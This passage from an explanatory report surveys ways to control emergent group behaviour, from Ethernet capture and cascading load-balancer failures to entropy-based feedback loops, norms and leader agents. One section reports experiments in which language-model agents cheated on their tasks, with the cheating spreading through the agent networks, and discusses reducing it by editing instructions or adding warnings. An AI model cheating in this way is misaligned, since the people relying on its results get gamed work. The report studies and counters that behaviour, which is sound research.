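With just two busy computers, however, the rule can keep one of them from sending. A course exercise in *Ethernet* (May, 2026) starts with computers A and B colliding. Each picks a number, and the lower number goes first. A happens to pick 0 and B picks 1, so A sends its packet while B waits. A then tries to send its next packet just as B retries its old one, and they collide again. This is the first collision for A's new packet but the second for B's, so A picks from 0 to 1 and B from 0 to 3, which makes A more likely to go first again.

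The table gives the exact probabilities, assuming that each collision is the first for A's current packet.

| Collisions so far on B's packet | B picks from | A goes next | They collide again | B goes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 0 to 3 | 62.5% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 0 to 7 | 81.3% | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 0 to 15 | 90.6% | 6.3% | 3.1% |

Each time A wins, its next win becomes more likely, which engineers call the Ethernet capture effect. B's long waits would be appropriate on a crowded cable, but B collides only with A. The patent *Method and apparatus for use in a network of the ethernet type* (Hawe, Lauck and colleagues, 1995) also describes capture as a problem of networks with few active computers.

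Ramakrishnan and Yang measured a substantial loss of performance from capture. Their fix changes the backoff rule only when a computer that has just transmitted without interruption tries to send again. It overcame the unfairness in a detailed simulation. *TCP Local Area Normal behaviour?* (Ramakrishnan, 2005) reports that Digital Equipment later built a solution into its Ethernet chips. The problem is less relevant in newer wired networks, where computers can send and receive at the same time, but it can still arise in wireless ones.

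### How load balancers spread a failure

*Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* (Mogul, 2006) drew attention to unwanted emergent behaviour in software. Szabo and colleagues cite Mogul for failures of load balancers, programs that share out requests among servers, in a distributed system with several tiers. Later reports from large companies explain in more detail how load balancers can go wrong.

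Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes how an overload in one cluster of servers can bring down a whole service. Suppose four clusters can each handle 100 requests a second and each receives 80. If one crashes, the load balancer divides its requests among the other three, which are then overloaded at about 107 each. If another crashes, the last two receive 160 each. Had each cluster started with 70 requests a second, the first crash would have left the other three with about 93 each, and the service would have kept running. Google warns that the failure can spread within a couple of minutes because load balancers react quickly.

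If a load balancer sends each request to the least busy server, a newly added server gets all the new traffic at once because it is always the least busy. High Scalability's *Problem* recommends choosing servers at random or in rotation when the load balancer may have incorrect information about them.

Removing the original cause doesn't always end a failure. Facebook's *Solving the mystery of link imbalance* describes parallel network links, one of which sometimes stayed overloaded while the others had spare capacity. Congestion, a hardware fault or a burst of database queries could start the imbalance, but it continued after the trigger had gone because of how the software reused connections. The software picked the connection that had most recently finished a query. In a burst, queries on the congested link finished last, so the software picked connections on that link first the next time.

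In *Emergent Misbehavior*, Rushby observes that Mogul's examples mostly involve lost performance and fairness, and thinks such failures are probably "just unexpected" rather than emergent. Whether they are called emergent makes little difference to the repair, since engineers have to find out how the components affect one another either way.

### Choosing the rules in advance

Designers can try to prevent such failures by simulating a group under many rules or settings and keeping the ones that produce the best group behaviour. For a flock of boids, they might vary how strongly the boids avoid each other until the flock stays together without collisions.

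Chen and colleagues describe two studies, by Ming and co-authors (2024) and Jiang and co-authors (2024), that applied this approach to box-pushing. Both looked for designs that complete the task reliably and save time and energy. Ming's team gave the agents fixed rules and used surrogate models, quick approximations fitted to a limited number of simulations, to estimate how new settings would perform without simulating them. Jiang's team had the agents learn their behaviour from rewards.

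Both teams also used a "compromise decision support problem", a standard method for handling goals that conflict. The designer sets a target for each goal, gives each goal a weight, and looks for the design with the smallest weighted shortfall. Suppose the targets are 40 steps and 100 units of energy, and there are two candidate designs:

| Design | Steps | Energy | Shortfall with equal weights | Shortfall if time counts for 80% |
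|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 (25% over) | 100 (on target) | 12.5% | 20% |
| B | 40 (on target) | 140 (40% over) | 20% | 8% |

Design A is better if time and energy matter equally, and B is better if time matters most. Designers therefore need to state their priorities clearly before the search can find the "best" group behaviour.

Even then, a search can determine what the group achieves but not how the group achieves it. In Chen and colleagues' own box-pushing study, teams trained with identical rewards developed different patterns of leadership. A good average score could also hide a rare but serious failure. *Formalization of Weak Emergence in Multiagent Systems* points out that researchers who engineer a wanted emergent behaviour tend not to analyse its potential side effects.

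Sometimes designers can avoid the search by choosing a rule whose effect on the group they can work out exactly. Google's *Load Balancing in the Datacenter* describes, for example, a system in which each client program connects to only some of the servers, because every connection uses memory and processing time. If 300 clients each choose 90 of 300 servers at random, the servers average 90 connections each, but in one calculation the number ranged from 57 to 109.

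Google's solution is to number the clients and divide them into rounds. All the clients in a round shuffle the list of servers in the same way, and each takes a different portion of it. With 12 servers and three connections per client, the four clients in a round cover every server exactly once. This spreads the load evenly without the clients communicating. In Bedau's terms, the result has a short-cut derivation, so it is not weakly emergent. Engineers who can achieve what they want in this way have less emergent behaviour to manage.

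### Measuring and adjusting a running system

Designers can't anticipate every condition, so some systems include a way to correct the group while it runs. Organic computing, the branch of engineering that gave rise to Mnif and Müller-Schloer's entropy measure, uses an "observer/controller architecture":

1. The agents organise themselves by following their own rules.
2. An observer collects data about them and condenses it into a few indicators, such as an entropy score.
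3. A controller compares the indicators with goals that a person has set.
4. If the group is off course, the controller intervenes, for example by changing a parameter of the agents' rules or something in their surroundings.
5. The observer measures the result, and the cycle repeats.

In Richter's simulation of chickens that crowd round a wounded bird, for instance, the observer could detect the crowd and the controller could scatter it with a loud noise. The agents do not need the controller's permission to act, so they can keep working if it breaks down.

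*Towards adaptive multi-robot systems* (Hrabia, Lützenberger and Albayrak) reviews a similar cycle for software that adapts itself, in which the software monitors, analyses, plans and executes. It also reports a distinction by Di Marzo Serugendo and co-authors between "strong" self-organising systems, which have no explicit central control, and "weak" ones, which may have some central control inside the system. A swarm with a central controller is therefore at most weakly self-organising. These terms are unrelated to strong and weak emergence.

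Kalantari, Nazemi and Masoumi (2021) applied a feedback loop of this kind to a simulation of NASA's Autonomous Nano Technology Swarm, a proposed mission in which about 1,000 small spacecraft would explore the asteroid belt. The loop used the swarm's entropy as its indicator. Chen and colleagues report that it improved the swarm's coordination and efficiency.

An invented example with 12 spacecraft illustrates how such a loop could work. The goal is an even spread over four asteroids, which has an entropy of 2 bits. If nine spacecraft gather at one asteroid and one goes to each of the others, the entropy is 1.21 bits. The controller responds by making the spacecraft avoid one another more strongly. When six are at the first asteroid and two are at each of the others, the entropy has risen to 1.79 bits, so the controller can start to weaken the avoidance.

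Entropy is of limited use for this purpose because it doesn't depend on which asteroid is crowded. A controller that relied on entropy alone could adjust a setting for the whole swarm, but it would need more detailed data to determine which spacecraft to move.

How often the controller checks the swarm also matters. If it checks too rarely, the harm may be done before the next measurement. But if the spacecraft take an hour to move between asteroids and the controller checks every minute, it will keep strengthening avoidance before the first adjustment has had any effect. The swarm may then scatter too far, and the controller will have to reverse course. Feedback loops can therefore produce unwanted group behaviour of their own. Hrabia and colleagues cite a 2009 survey by Brun and co-authors, which found that researchers had paid too little attention to detecting unintended behaviour in self-adaptive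 systems.

### Encouraging useful norms

A controller can adjust agents only if it has access to them. In an open network, the agents may belong to different companies and have different goals. Haynes, Luck and colleagues, in *Engineering the emergence of norms*, suggest managing such groups through social norms, as human societies do. They divide the work into three steps:

1. **Detect** a pattern of behaviour that might become a norm.
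2. **Evaluate** whether it benefits individual agents and the system as a whole.
3. **Encourage** it if it is useful, or discourage it if it is harmful.

They distinguish norms from conventions. A convention is a stable pattern without obligation, so anyone who departs from it suffers only the natural consequences, such as failing to coordinate. A norm also carries an obligation, and other members of the group may punish those who break it. By this definition, the shared letters in Flint Ashery and colleagues' naming game are conventions, because agents lost points for a mismatch under the rules of the game and no other agent chose to punish them.

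Conventions and norms need different kinds of support. If everyone benefits from doing the same thing, as when drivers keep to the same side of the road, making the convention widely known may be enough. If an agent can gain by breaking a norm, some form of sanction is usually necessary. In an example from Haynes and colleagues, many drivers keep to the speed limit partly because of social pressure, but persistent speeders may feel none. Spreading the norm to them could make the roads safer.

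Haynes and colleagues quote a 1986 definition by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which a norm exists to the extent that individuals usually act in a certain way and are often punished when others see them doing otherwise. An engineer could therefore, in principle, measure progress in establishing a norm by tracking the share of agents that comply and the share of visible violations that are punished.

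However, norms are a slow and uncertain way to control a group. Haynes and colleagues draw on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who identified three weaknesses of societies that rely on social norms alone. People may disagree about what a norm requires, nobody can change it deliberately, and enforcement is haphazard. Formal laws can help with all three but do not always override a norm. Seat-belt laws changed behaviour quickly, but army officers kept duelling after it became illegal because their peers expected them to defend their honour.

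A useful norm may lapse if agents stop complying, or become harmful if the agents' circumstances change. Haynes and colleagues therefore recommend re-evaluating established norms from time to time.

### Steering through a few members

Hrabia and colleagues describe how an operator can steer a robot swarm by controlling a few "leaders", which the other robots follow, or "predators", which they avoid. A sheepdog moves a flock in the same way. The nearest sheep move away from the dog, and the others stay close to their neighbours, so the flock moves as a group. The leaders and predators may be real robots or virtual ones that exist only in the data the other robots receive. A person can also join the swarm in either role, which is known as "assistive swarming".

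In a flock of boids, one boid could lead by ignoring the alignment rule and flying towards a target. Its neighbours would partly match its heading, their neighbours would partly match theirs, and the turn could spread. This would use the flock's existing rules, without access to the other boids' programs. But a boid responds only to others within a certain radius, so the leader would lose any boids that had drifted too far away. It might also leave the flock behind if it turned too sharply.

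Hrabia and colleagues see guides as useful for directing a swarm during a mission but less helpful for designing one, because guiding mostly relies on rules the designer has already chosen. Those rules determine how many guides the group needs. In Flint Ashery and colleagues' naming game, the share needed varied so widely that an operator would have to measure it for each group rather than assume a few guides will be enough.

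The effect can also persist after the guides are gone, as it did when De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues removed the agents that had changed a group's opinion. This is convenient if the change is useful, but it also means that removing the agents responsible for a harmful change will not undo it, just as removing the trigger did not end Facebook's link imbalance.

### Changing what language-model agents read

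Language-model agents respond to text, so designers can change a group's behaviour by rewriting the agents' instructions or choosing which messages they see. In Vaid's experiments, one sentence in the team instructions accounted for most of the cheating before agents had interacted. Deleting such a sentence is easy and takes effect immediately.

Once a cheat had appeared, warnings from honest agents almost stopped cheating from spreading through the networks. Reversing acceptance of the cheat worked less well.

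Limiting which agents can see each other's work might also reduce cheating, since agents with a cheating neighbour cheated far more often than those without. But with fewer links, agents would also see fewer warnings and fewer good solutions, so this comparison does not show what the overall effect of removing links would be.

Changing prompts can affect coordination without improving results, as Riedl found in the guessing game. Designers should therefore measure both the outcome they care about and the group behaviour they expect to produce it. Itkin's approach of replacing agents with simple fitted rules could let designers try many changes first with fewer resources, at least in groups where every agent responds to the same information.

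### What each method requires

The methods differ in what designers must measure first, how quickly they take effect, and whether anyone has tried them outside a simulation.

| Method | What to measure first | How quickly it acts | Use outside simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a local rule | How each component's response affects the others | Once the new rule is installed | Digital Equipment's Ethernet chips and Google's data centres |
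| Search for rules or rewards | The group's performance over many simulated runs | Only before deployment; a new problem needs a new search | None in the box-pushing studies |
| Observer and controller | An indicator of the group's state and its target value | After one or more cycles of measurement | None for Kalantari's spacecraft |
| Norms | How common a behaviour is and whether it helps | Usually slowly | Human societies, with mixed results |
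| Guiding agents | How strongly members respond to a guide | As fast as the response spreads between neighbours | Sheepdogs, and people leading robot swarms |
| New instructions for language models | How often agents misbehave with and without the change | From the next reply | Real models, but only in set tasks |

Fixing a local rule has the best record in practice, but engineers usually do it after something has gone wrong and they have worked out why. There is less evidence that methods meant to handle unfamiliar behaviour work.

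### Does control remove adaptability?

People often build multi-agent systems because the agents can adapt to unplanned conditions. Haynes and colleagues warn that rigid control can make such a system less useful, since the agents may need to solve unexpected problems with abilities their designers did not foresee. Gomez (2009), in *11/3 Reviews*, a set of student reviews of Mogul's paper, is similarly concerned that blocking emergent behaviour in software could take away something programmers want. *Formalization of Weak Emergence in Multiagent Systems* treats it as a beneficial emergent property when people use software for tasks its designer never intended.

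This is a serious objection to any control that treats every departure from a target as a fault. If nine of the 12 spacecraft gathered at one asteroid because it turned out to be unusually interesting, a loop with a fixed entropy target would send them away. The objection is much weaker against a narrow repair such as Ramakrishnan and Yang's, which changes the computers' behaviour only when one of them is about to capture the cable.

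Hrabia and colleagues describe a middle course, "controlled autonomy", in which agents adapt freely within predefined bounds. Prokopenko (2009), whom they cite, similarly suggests guiding self-organisation by limiting its scope, setting its speed or ruling out some options. The agents can still find their own solutions among the options that remain. But the designer has to know in advance which options are dangerous, which isn't possible when the harm is unexpected.

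Haynes and colleagues' second step, evaluating a behaviour before deciding whether to discourage it, is the most direct answer to the objection. But evaluation takes time, and a cascade of server failures may take only a couple of minutes. It therefore makes sense to set automatic limits for fast, harmful failures and to let people judge slower or less harmful behaviour before anyone suppresses it.

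Automatic limits also need testing against healthy but unusual behaviour. In one of Google's systems, a client stopped sending requests to a server once it had a set number unfinished there, typically 100, because a backlog suggested that the server was overloaded. Some servers handled requests that normally stayed open for a long time, so clients reached the limit while these servers still had plenty of capacity. In some cases, every server became unreachable. Raising the limit can prevent this, but clients still cannot tell from the count of unfinished requests whether a server is overloaded or just slow to respond.
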